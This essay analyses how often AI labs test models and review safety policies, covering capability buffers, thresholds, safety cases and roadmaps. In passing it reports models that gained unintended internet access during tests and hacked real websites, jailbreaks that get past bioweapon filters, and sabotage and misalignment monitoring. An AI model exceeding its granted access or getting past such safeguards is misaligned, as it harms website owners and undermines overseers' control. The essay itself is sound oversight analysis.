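A lab that can't predict when its models will become dangerous can still test them often and set a warning threshold below the dangerous level of capability. The gap between the two levels is the capability buffer. London leaves a similar gap between the sea level that triggers raising a river wall and the level at which the wall becomes too low. Labs set out their testing schedules and buffers in their scaling policies, so the policies are evidence of how much warning each lab thinks it needs, or at least how much it was willing to promise.

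### Anthropic's testing intervals

Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. It promised to test its models every three months and to leave a sixfold buffer, meaning that a test should give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

Anthropic (2026) reports in a public log of changes to the policy that one round of tests in the first year finished three days late because the teams were still improving how they drew out the model's abilities. Some tests lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it explains, the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

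The three-day delay was harmless, because effective compute grows by less than 2 percent in three days if it grows ninefold a year, as in the policy's own illustration. But three extra months between tests let it grow by a further factor of 9^(1/4), or about 1.7. The longer interval was therefore justified if the abilities that thorough tests reveal and rushed tests miss are equivalent to at least a 1.7-fold increase in effective compute, which is plausible. If progress were twice as fast, they would have to be equivalent to a threefold increase.

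The 2024 version also called for a new assessment once effective compute had grown fourfold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, this takes 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. If it grows 81-fold a year, this takes 3.8 months, so the compute limit comes first. A limit based on effective compute therefore shortens the time between assessments when progress speeds up.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version contains no such number. The company now publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. Each report describes the models as they were on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic also publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analyzed. If a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research,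 the company has 30 days to publish such an analysis.

Thirty days is short enough, because even at 81-fold growth a year, effective compute rises by only about 43 percent in that time. However, the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the model could pose greater risks, and the policy has no deadline for that determination.

### How long a sixfold buffer lasts

A model may pass the alarm level the day after a test, in which case the lab won't find out until the next one. It then needs time to put safeguards in place. If effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, the buffer has to satisfy

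buffer ≥ g^(review interval + lead time)

with both times in years. This is the formula for London's trigger, adapted to a quantity that multiplies. We can also turn it around to find how long a given buffer lasts, which is log(buffer)/log(g) years. The table shows the result for a sixfold buffer, and how much of that time remains for building safeguards if the model passed the alarm level just after a test.

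| Growth in effective compute | Buffer lasts | Time left with 3-month interval | Time left with 6-month interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× a year | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 81× a year (double the rate of progress) | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | None: danger comes 1.1 months before the next test |

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision that introduced the six-month interval, so the last column never described its actual policy. The column still shows what happens when a lab keeps its schedule while progress speeds up. The second row is a realistic case because METR found that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast.

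Anthropic was already building its stronger protections against misuse, known as ASL-3, in October 2024 and switched them on in May 2025, so the lead time was at least seven months. Adding the three months between tests gives ten months, which means the buffer should be at least 9^(10/12), or 6.2. The original policy's numbers are surprisingly consistent with each other, provided that progress continued at the ordinary rate.

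With tests every six months, the same safeguards need a buffer of about 11. If progress were twice as fast, the buffer would have to be 39 with tests every three months and 117 with tests every six months. A buffer of 117 would be of little use as a warning, because it would be triggered by models far too weak to be a concern. The answer in that case is to start work on the safeguards immediately, as it would be for London's river wall if the sea could rise very fast.

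Testing more often isn't enough either, because even with continuous testing, a seven-month lead time at 81-fold growth would require a buffer of 13. The lab could reduce the lead time by building safeguards before any test calls for them, or it could slow down. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If progress stopped completely during the delay, the safety teams would gain about as much time as they would from cutting the review interval from six months to four and a half.

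The formula also treats growth as smooth, but new models arrive in steps. If a lab trains its next model with ten times the effective compute of the last one, that one training run will exceed a sixfold buffer. The lab can partly solve this by testing the model during training.

### Why Anthropic gave up the number

Anthropic had trouble with the buffer even at the ordinary rate of progress. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish a sixfold buffer, and it could not confidently predict from its methods how far a model was from the dangerous level. It relied on past observations and rough predictions instead. The company thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

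A lab measures test scores, but the buffer is defined in effective compute. To decide which score should trigger the alarm, the lab has to forecast how much the score would rise with six times the effective compute. Forecasting a particular skill in this way is harder than forecasting a broad measure. In the earlier example of puzzles with 20 steps, steady improvement on each step took the score from almost nothing to 67 percent, so an alarm set at 20 percent would leave very little warning.

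Weak testing also shrinks the buffer. If the testers fail to draw out abilities worth a factor of two, a sixfold buffer is really threefold. That lasts six months if growth is ninefold a year, but only three months if it is 81-fold. At the faster rate, the buffer would be gone by the next test even on the original three-month schedule.

Anthropic was therefore right that the number suggested more precision than its tests could provide. The 2024 version replaced it with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect performance on the same tests. Such forecasts are arguably more useful, since a lab can compare them with the next model's actual score. But outsiders can't check an informal estimate that the lab doesn't publish, whereas they could check whether a sixfold buffer was large enough for a given growth rate.

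### OpenAI and Google test by event

OpenAI and Google mostly schedule their tests around models rather than calendar dates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to measure dangerous capabilities during development and before deployment. Because OpenAI now releases models more often, it combines quick tests that it can run at scale with periodic deeper studies that check whether the quick tests still work.

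OpenAI has two thresholds in each area of risk. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. The lower threshold can serve as a warning for the higher one, and OpenAI explicitly uses it this way for AI self-improvement. Large investments in safety and security have to be in place at Critical, so OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. This is sensible, but the framework includes no estimate of how long a model will take to get from High to Critical.

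In 2025 OpenAI had not specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, and its framework called for a halt to further development until it had. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. Given suitable tools, Astra could find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction.

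The public had at least two weeks' warning, compared with the seven months or more that Anthropic spent on its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI's staff may have seen the result coming for longer. Even so, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after Astra had neared the threshold. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. A company has more room to choose cheap safeguards if it designs them before the model exists.

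Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the buffer rule. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical capability level to show when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress suggests that this buffer is too small, Google may test more often or move the threshold. Google therefore treats the buffer as dependent on both the pace of progress and the interval between tests, but it doesn't publish a figure for either. Its definition of the alert threshold also doesn't mention the time needed to build safeguards.

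Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and again if a later version is capable enough to undermine the case for its safety. It also runs lighter checks during development. When a model sets off an alert, Google may raise the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the threshold was too low to begin with, but Google could also get into the habit of raising the threshold after each alert without adding safeguards.

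*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's April 2026 edition added a lower class of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both kinds of threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lower threshold helps planners because staff can practice using safeguards before they face a more dangerous model.

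### Planning one level ahead

All three companies leave some future safeguards undecided. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy outlined the protections needed for two levels beyond its current models, although it never clearly defined the higher levels. The new policy covers only the next level, because Anthropic came to see lists of controls for more advanced models as too rigid. Google may wait to choose specific safeguards until a model reaches the level that requires them. OpenAI left its Critical safeguards to be worked out later.

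The oil companies that faced unpredictable prices also made their plans shorter and less detailed. For a lab, planning one level ahead works if its models take longer to reach the next level than the safeguards take to build. Suppose two levels are a factor of nine apart in effective compute, and the lab has a year between them at the ordinary rate of progress. At double the rate it has six months, so if the safeguards take seven months, it has to start on them before its models reach the first level. As progress speeds up, the same lead time covers more levels, so the planning horizon of a lab that plans a fixed number of levels ahead gets shorter.

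### Intervals set by law

All twelve company policies that METR compared include provisions for updating them. Governments now also set minimum frequencies for reviewing such policies. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws that apply to the largest developers. New York's interval in the table comes from the bill its legislature passed in 2025, before the governor negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

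| | Assessing models | Reviewing the framework | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3–6 months, with extra analyses | No fixed interval | Threshold that Anthropic can meet by expectation |
| OpenAI | At each covered deployment and during development | Periodically, or after significant new information | Leading indicator for self-improvement |
| Google | Before the first outside release, and after material changes | At least yearly | Alert thresholds |
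| EU Code | Updated report at least every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | At least yearly | Estimated dates for reaching higher risk tiers |
| SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | At least yearly | None |
| RAISE Act | No fixed interval | Yearly | None |

California's quarterly summaries, the shortest interval in the table, set how often a company tells the state about its assessments, not how often it conducts them, and a company can propose a different schedule. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much the same information as the California summaries and the EU's reports. If so, one well-run assessment could provide the information for all three.

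Testing models only once a year would be far too slow, since effective compute could grow by a factor of nine or 81 within a year. A yearly review of the framework is easier to defend, because companies need some stability and the details of the tests can change between reviews.

The EU Code contains the clearest duty to forecast. Companies must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they can give a range or a probability distribution. METR's template for company frameworks (2025) includes a heading for these timelines. The ranges will probably be wide, given the record of AI forecasts, but they can still be useful because a lab building safeguards mainly needs to know the earliest plausible date. A regulator could ask for that date and compare it with the lead time of the safeguards. If the lab says that a model could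 reach the next tier in four months and the safeguards will take seven, the regulator learns that the safeguards could be three months late, which is useful to know even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

A company can also treat a threshold as met because it expects to cross it. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the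 company's research is going.

Under its policy, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, provided two other conditions hold. The doubled rate must be at least twice the fastest rate it has seen over three or more generations of models without such help, and it must be plausible that automated research is responsible for much of the change and that further acceleration will follow.

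The other two companies define similar thresholds differently. Google's applies when a model has been used to accelerate AI development and progress has substantially accelerated as a result, so it can be met only after the acceleration has happened. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can be met in either of two ways. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is that the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and keeps this up for several months.

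If "several" means three, OpenAI could train three more generations of models, about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, before the lagging indicator confirmed the acceleration. An observed acceleration is good evidence, but it comes too late to be much use as a warning.

Under the buffer rule, a lab that acts on an expected change can spend the whole period on safeguards, because it doesn't have to wait for the change to show up in its tests. If progress then slows, the lab will have done some of the work too early, but this usually does little harm, especially with measures such as keeping better records of what AI systems do inside the company.

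This approach is weak because outsiders can't easily check a lab's expectations, and a lab that doesn't want to act can expect less. External reviewers help, but they take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's models as of July 15 and came out on November 5. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. At double the rate of progress, effective compute would have grown about fourfold in the 16 weeks between those dates, using up most of a sixfold buffer. A review on this schedule can help keep a company honest, but it comes too late to provide the early warning.

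It is also unclear what follows from Anthropic's declaration. For this threshold, the company plans ambitious security projects, close monitoring of its AI development, and Risk Reports with outside review. But its detailed rules make outside review automatic only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. Otherwise, a review happens only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests one. If the company has met the threshold but no single model has, Anthropic could argue that the automatic review does not yet apply. It could remove this doubt by tying the review to its determination that the company has met the threshold.

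### A limit measured by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki favors.

Perplexity's big advantage under the buffer rule is that a lab can measure it throughout training with little compute. This cuts the review interval almost to zero, so the buffer has to cover little more than the lead time. All labs could also report perplexity, whereas each lab decides for itself what "significantly more capable" means.

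Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, notably what it learns from reinforcement learning, and that a lab could game the measure. Kaplan also argued that a limit on perplexity would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit doesn't apply.

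These objections are strong. The earlier example of a model that never writes the letter Z shows that a model can have terrible perplexity and still be dangerous. Ivanov estimates that models with equal loss improved about half as fast as the best models overall, which suggests that a limit would slow progress without stopping it. The remaining progress might even speed up if labs moved researchers and computing power to it.

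Perplexity could still be useful as one of several triggers. If a new model's perplexity is much lower than expected, the lab has a good reason to run its full set of safety tests early. But it would be a mistake to skip the tests because perplexity had barely changed.

### Does a policy that keeps changing bind anyone?

Anthropic put five versions of its scaling policy into force in 134 days, between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The first version had lasted almost 13 months.

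| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Rewrites the policy, removes the implied promise to pause, and adds Risk Reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and the rules for extra analyses |
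| 3.4 | July 8 | Revises the threshold for automated research again, limits which staff must see full reports, and requires disclosure of redactions |

A critic could fairly say that a company that can rewrite its rules every few weeks isn't bound by them. The timing of the February rewrite supports this criticism. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold and kept a version of the higher one.

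The biggest loss was Anthropic's promise to pause. The company had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. It now argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also note that Anthropic mostly grades its own work.

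In Anthropic's defense, several of its fixed rules were out of date. It had written some tests into the first policy as placeholders and soon found better ones. It had also originally required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own, but later decided that the levels of this ability it had chosen didn't require them. A lab that followed these rules exactly would have spent time on tests it no longer believed in.

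Strict rules can also discourage honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that the company would pause. They also point out that a footnote let the company lower its standards if competitors did not match them. They conclude that admitting such constraints is better than leaving in place a promise that the company won't fulfill.

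The November declaration fits this argument. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerated research even though the July revision had narrowed the test in one respect. A constant or slowing rate of progress no longer counts, even if AI tools make it much faster than it would otherwise be. But the declaration is weak evidence that the policy binds the company, because it is much easier to declare a threshold met when that doesn't require a pause. Anthropic had another reason to disclose this, since investors can sue over risks that a securities filing leaves out.

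The revisions also both tightened and loosened the policy. The Trust's new powers in April made it stricter. The July version loosened it by letting Anthropic show unredacted reports to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, but tightened it by requiring the company to disclose redactions. Counting revisions is therefore a poor way to tell whether a policy is getting weaker. Rijo counts only four editions of Google's framework in 23 months, but Google left itself more discretion to begin with, and vague rules rarely need revising.

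The charge and the reply are mostly about different parts of the policy. Tests and lists of safeguards go out of date, and a lab should be free to improve them. It has much less reason to keep changing who can approve a risky decision, how long it may go without publishing an assessment, or what must happen when a model crosses a threshold. A lab can keep those rules unchanged for a year without having to predict what its models will be able to do.

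Anthropic records each change publicly, but it only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It could instead apply stricter rules immediately and delay looser ones by one review interval, say six months. This would work like a frozen production schedule that planners may break only to prevent harm. Under such a rule, the February rewrite could still have removed the old threshold for automated research, but Anthropic would have had to apply that threshold to the models it built before August.

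## Safety cases: how long the argument stays valid

An argument that a particular model is safe may fail within weeks, even though a lab can leave the rules in its scaling policy unchanged for a year. A safety case's validity period is how long a lab can rely on its assumptions before it must check them again. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that when and how to update safety cases after deployment still needed research. Anthropic has since published several long arguments of this kind, and later events have tested some of them.

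### The parts that can fail

A safety case has four parts: a claim about what is safe and in what setting, evidence such as test results, an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions behind that argument. Suppose a lab releases a coding assistant and argues that it won't help amateurs break into hospital computers.

| Part | Example | How it can go out of date |
|---|---|---|
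| Claim | The assistant is safe for 10,000 business customers | The lab opens it to the public |
| Argument | An attack takes 20 steps, and the assistant fails before the end | Someone finds an attack that takes five |
| Evidence | It completed 1 of 50 simulated attacks | Engineers discover that a faulty setup made 30 of the attacks impossible |
| Assumption | Testers got as much out of it as an attacker could | Users find better prompts or connect it to better tools |

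A new model can undermine several parts at once, because the old results describe a different system.

The lab will know about some of these changes in advance, since it chooses when to release a model and to whom. But it may not hear about a better prompting technique until someone has used it. In the example of the faulty test, the case was already wrong when the lab finished it.

### Weak models and strong safeguards

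Most AI safety cases argue either that the model can't do serious harm or that safeguards would stop it. In an early account of its work on safety cases, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, which lacked the abilities behind certain severe risks. The argument that a model can't do serious harm gets weaker as models improve.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, couldn't automate its research. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would rule out the abilities of an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. On most of a second set, it scored at or near the maximum. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement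 for an entry-level researcher within three months. The claim was probably still true, but the tests could no longer support it.

Anthropic's safety argument for chemical and biological weapons relied on safeguards, at least for its stronger models. Filters check requests and answers, and block dangerous ones. This argument can remain valid for several models, because a good filter works however capable the model is. It can also fail suddenly if someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards.

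Anthropic had expected powerful, publicly known jailbreaks that work on almost any question to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It can tolerate short lapses because it believes an amateur would need help over weeks or months. If an attacker needs help on 30 separate days and a jailbreak works one day in five, the project would take about 150 days. But Anthropic admits that a single long session might be enough. Better models make that more likely, so they can weaken an argument from safeguards too.

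Lack of capability is the more durable argument for an old model well below the dangerous level, because no jailbreak can extract knowledge the model doesn't have. In a trial of planning to acquire biological weapons, people who used Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as people who had only the internet. The ratio for Claude Opus 4 was 2.53, and Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections was 2.8. Sonnet 4's abilities can still grow as users find better prompts and tools, but probably more slowly than they would with a new generation of models.

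Safeguards also stop working if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for download, because anyone with the files can run it without the filters. For downloadable models, nearly the only safety argument that stays valid is that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

### Why a reactor can wait ten years

Nuclear regulators in many countries, including Britain and France, require a full safety review of each plant about every ten years, the interval the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends. In Britain, the operator of a site with large amounts of dangerous chemicals must review its safety report at least every five years. Operators in both industries must also review safety sooner if they make a significant change to the plant or learn important new safety information.

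Such long intervals make sense because steel and concrete age slowly and measurably. Radiation gradually makes a reactor vessel brittle, so operators place samples of the same steel closer to the fuel, where they age faster than the vessel wall. If the samples receive radiation at twice the rate of the wall, a sample tested after ten years shows roughly what the wall will be like after twenty. AI labs have no equally good way to look ahead, although a lab's unreleased models give it some idea of what the public will be using in a few months.

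Knowledge about a nuclear plant's risks can change much faster than the plant itself. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, European regulators re-examined their plants' defenses against earthquakes and floods without waiting for the next ten-year review, because the accident had cast doubt on assumptions about how severe a natural disaster could be. An AI lab can just as suddenly discover a new jailbreak or a flaw in its tests, so it needs a way to reopen a safety case early even if it has a good review schedule.

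### How often to check

Suppose the assumptions of a safety case fail on average once every ten months, and a failure is equally likely at any time. The chance that the case is out of date t months after a check is then 1 − e^(−t/10). If nobody notices a failure until the next check, we can also calculate the fraction of time the lab relies on an outdated case.

| Time between checks | Chance that the case is out of date by the next check | Share of the time the lab relies on an outdated case |
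|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 5% |
| 3 months | 26% | 14% |
| 6 months | 45% | 25% |
| 12 months | 70% | 42% |

If a nuclear plant's assumptions fail on average once a century and the plant reviews its safety case every ten years, there is a 10 percent chance that the case will be out of date by the next review. A lab whose assumptions fail on average every ten months would have to review its case monthly to keep the chance that low.

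Ten months is an invented figure, and it may be too high. In the February report, Anthropic listed 13 claims on which its argument about sabotage by AI models depended. If each claim fails independently once in five years on average, one of them will fail about every 4.6 months, and the chance that at least one fails within three months is 48 percent. In practice, failures are not independent, because one new model can undermine several claims together. They are also partly predictable, because the lab knows when it plans to release a model. The lab should therefore treat the argument as expiring at each of its own releases, and use the formula only for failures it can't foresee.

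### Watching the assumptions between reviews

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose updating a safety case continuously. They borrow from UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars that recommends "safety performance indicators". Each indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the case, with a limit beyond which the claim no longer holds. Software compares the case with the latest data, and people revise the parts that no longer fit. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a template for a case about hacking abilities, and caution that the initial argument still has to be correct, particularly for the most severe risks.

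The lab with the coding assistant could rerun its simulated attacks every month, using the best tools outsiders have published, and set a limit of 5 successful attacks out of 50. A security team that doesn't report to the product's managers would track the count. If it went over the limit, the lab would have a week to repair the argument or restrict the assistant. The lab would agree on this response in advance, because otherwise people could spend that week arguing about whether the result matters.

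Indicators are useful even if they miss some failures. If they immediately reveal half of the failures in the earlier example, the rest occur on average once every 20 months. With a review every six months, the lab would rely on an outdated case 14 percent of the time, the same as with a review every three months and no indicators.

Anthropic's list of 13 claims comes close to this design. It pairs each claim with events that would undermine the claim, unless further investigation showed otherwise.

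| Claim | Event that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Every widely used model has had an alignment audit, a set of tests for dangerous goals | The company widely deploys a newly fine-tuned model |
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does in a risky setting |
| Safeguards outside the model still work | A new model scores over 60 percent on a test of covert sabotage |
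| Progress is gradual | A new model has five times the reinforcement learning, or pretraining gains equivalent to five times the compute |

Several of these limits are precise enough for an outsider with the right data to check. Anthropic also describes a likely response to a few of the events, such as repeating part of the audit, but the list has no deadlines and names nobody to watch for the events.

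For its filters, the company monitors things like leaked passwords and black markets for jailbreaks. It pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions. If one appears to be worth more elsewhere, the company takes that as a warning that its reward may be too low. This indicator is clever because the price should rise before anyone can prove that jailbreaks are in use.

### Anthropic's case from February to August

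Anthropic requires each Risk Report to explain how the company will keep monitoring and reducing the risks, and to review what has changed since the last report. Reports can be six months apart, and each describes the company as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so the latest report may be seven months out of date.

Anthropic's February argument about sabotage covered its most capable model for at most six weeks. On April 7 the company published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equal to several release cycles. Anthropic was right to write a new case instead of extending the old one.

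Outside review took longer. On March 6, METR began reviewing the February section on automated research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) came out on May 8, a month after the Mythos update, and did not apply to Mythos Preview. The staff survey had asked about the following three months, and Anthropic had announced its conclusion about Opus 4.6 on February 10, so that period was also over or nearly over by May 8.

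METR found the report's evidence inadequate. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "less than 50 percent", which could mean 1 percent or 49. Five of the 16 staff first gave some other answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. One of the five never answered the question directly, and in the original version of its review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for counting this as a no. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it.

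Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own test results and months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. The case for Opus 4.6 had become stronger over time. This often happens when a model stays the same, although the case for a company often weakens as it keeps building new models.

The August report had a coverage date of July 15. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk estimate for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the argument's claims still implied a very low risk, but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. This is a sensible way to allow for assumptions that may have failed unnoticed.

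Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during tests, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. By that account, the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. US Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic asking it to commit to a full report on the three incidents, with a complete timeline. Mowshowitz reasonably asks how the company can be sure that its monitoring would reveal a misbehaving model. One way to find out would be to stage incidents and count how many the monitors catch.

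The August report also revealed a flaw in the case for the biological filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. One assumption behind the February argument was therefore already false when Anthropic published the argument, and the company downgraded its verdict in August. The formula for review intervals does not guard against this kind of error, because it covers only assumptions that were true to begin with.

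Anthropic's policy also allows a long delay before the public learns of such a problem. The company generally reports departures from its described safeguards in the next Risk Report, and the analyses it publishes between reports are about new models. It could publish a short notice within 30 days of finding a serious failure, the same deadline it sets itself for a riskier internal model.

### Trials that end too late

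Some evidence takes so long to collect that the model tested is no longer the newest when the results arrive. Anthropic explains in its announcement of version 3.0 of its scaling policy that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company therefore supported a large wet-lab trial, which studies practical work in a real laboratory. The results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

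Evidence that a model is dangerous stays useful for much longer than evidence that it is safe. Suppose a trial of whether a model gives amateurs dangerous help takes nine months, and a new model appears every three. The tested model will be three generations old when the results arrive. If it gave dangerous help, its successors very probably can too, so the lab can still act on the result. If it did not, the lab has learned little about the newer models.

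A lab can still get some value from a reassuring result by also running the quick tests on the old model, which helps it learn what a given score means in a real laboratory. It can also avoid needing the trial, as Anthropic does by giving its strongest models the stronger protections without a new trial. Anthropic saves its expensive trials, which measure how much a model helps people, for weaker models that might not need those protections.

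### Whether to cover models that don't exist yet

A lab could save some rewriting by making its safety case cover future models too. Anthropic (2025) tried this in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low and that this conclusion would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Most of the evidence ran only to August 20, ten weeks before METR's review came out on October 28. A report that takes this long may be out of date when people first read it unless it allows for newer models.

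The allowance can't be very large. One limit in the February list is an improvement in reasoning equal to three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. A lab moving at twice that pace will reach it in six weeks. The limit on pretraining is looser. It is a fivefold gain in effective compute, which takes almost nine months if effective compute grows ninefold a year. The safety case needs to be reviewed as soon as a model passes the tighter limit.

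Smaller changes need less work. Anthropic exempts a fine-tuning run if it uses less than 5 percent of the fine-tuning compute of a model the company has already tested and there is good reason to expect no substantial change in behavior. For a similar model built on the same base, Anthropic suggests repeating only part of the audit.

The lab decides whether a new model falls within the safety case's scope, and it will be tempted to say yes when a release date is close. According to Mowshowitz, by August the part of the report on misalignment covered only present models, including those the company used internally. He would also have liked projections of future risks. Projections would help the lab decide which safeguards to start building, but they are too uncertain to justify a release. A safety case should cover a future model only within limits that the lab can measure before deployment.

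Constant rewriting has drawbacks too. The August report ran to 186 pages, and METR needed nine weeks to review one section of the February report. Monthly editions would take staff away from improving the safeguards, and no outside reviewer could keep up. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by one of the pilot's authors, says that Anthropic had committed to similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier. The company no longer promises a full report with every such model.

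People who must repeatedly produce a long document may also stop thinking about what is in it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had become a paperwork exercise, because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway.

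A lab can keep the work of updating a safety case manageable by giving each claim its own expiry date and rewriting only those that have expired or failed. A claim about how governments use the model might last six months, while one about what the newest model can hide from its testers should expire when the next model arrives.

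## Dated roadmaps at labs and safety organizations

A lab that knows when its current safety argument will expire also has to plan when the next safeguard will be ready. Anthropic publishes these dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its scaling policy requires. The roadmap is less than a year old, but several of its dates have already passed, and the company keeps an archive of old goals that outsiders can check.

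The semiconductor roadmap set dates so that rival companies would be ready at the same time. Anthropic's dates serve a similar purpose inside one company, because many of the goals need several departments to work together. Anthropic (2026) hopes that stating them publicly will act as a "forcing function". The dates are therefore more targets than forecasts, though anyone who plans other work around them has to treat them as forecasts.

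### What became of the first goals

By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had closed seven goals. The table follows the archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). Dates are in 2026 unless marked.

| Goal | Set | Target | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on data retention | Feb 19 | Apr 1 | High | Finished Mar 29 |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | Feb 19 | Apr 1 | High | Done by Apr 2 |
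| Secure environment, first phase | Apr 2 | May 15 | None given | Moved to Sep 30, then "broadly" achieved |
| Prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | Apr 2 | Sep 30 | None given | Finished by Sep 30 |
| Proposals for policymakers | Feb 19 | Jul 1 | None given | Counted as met on Jul 8 |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's constitution | Feb 19 | Oct 1 | Moderate to high, depending on the part | Retired Oct 19 |
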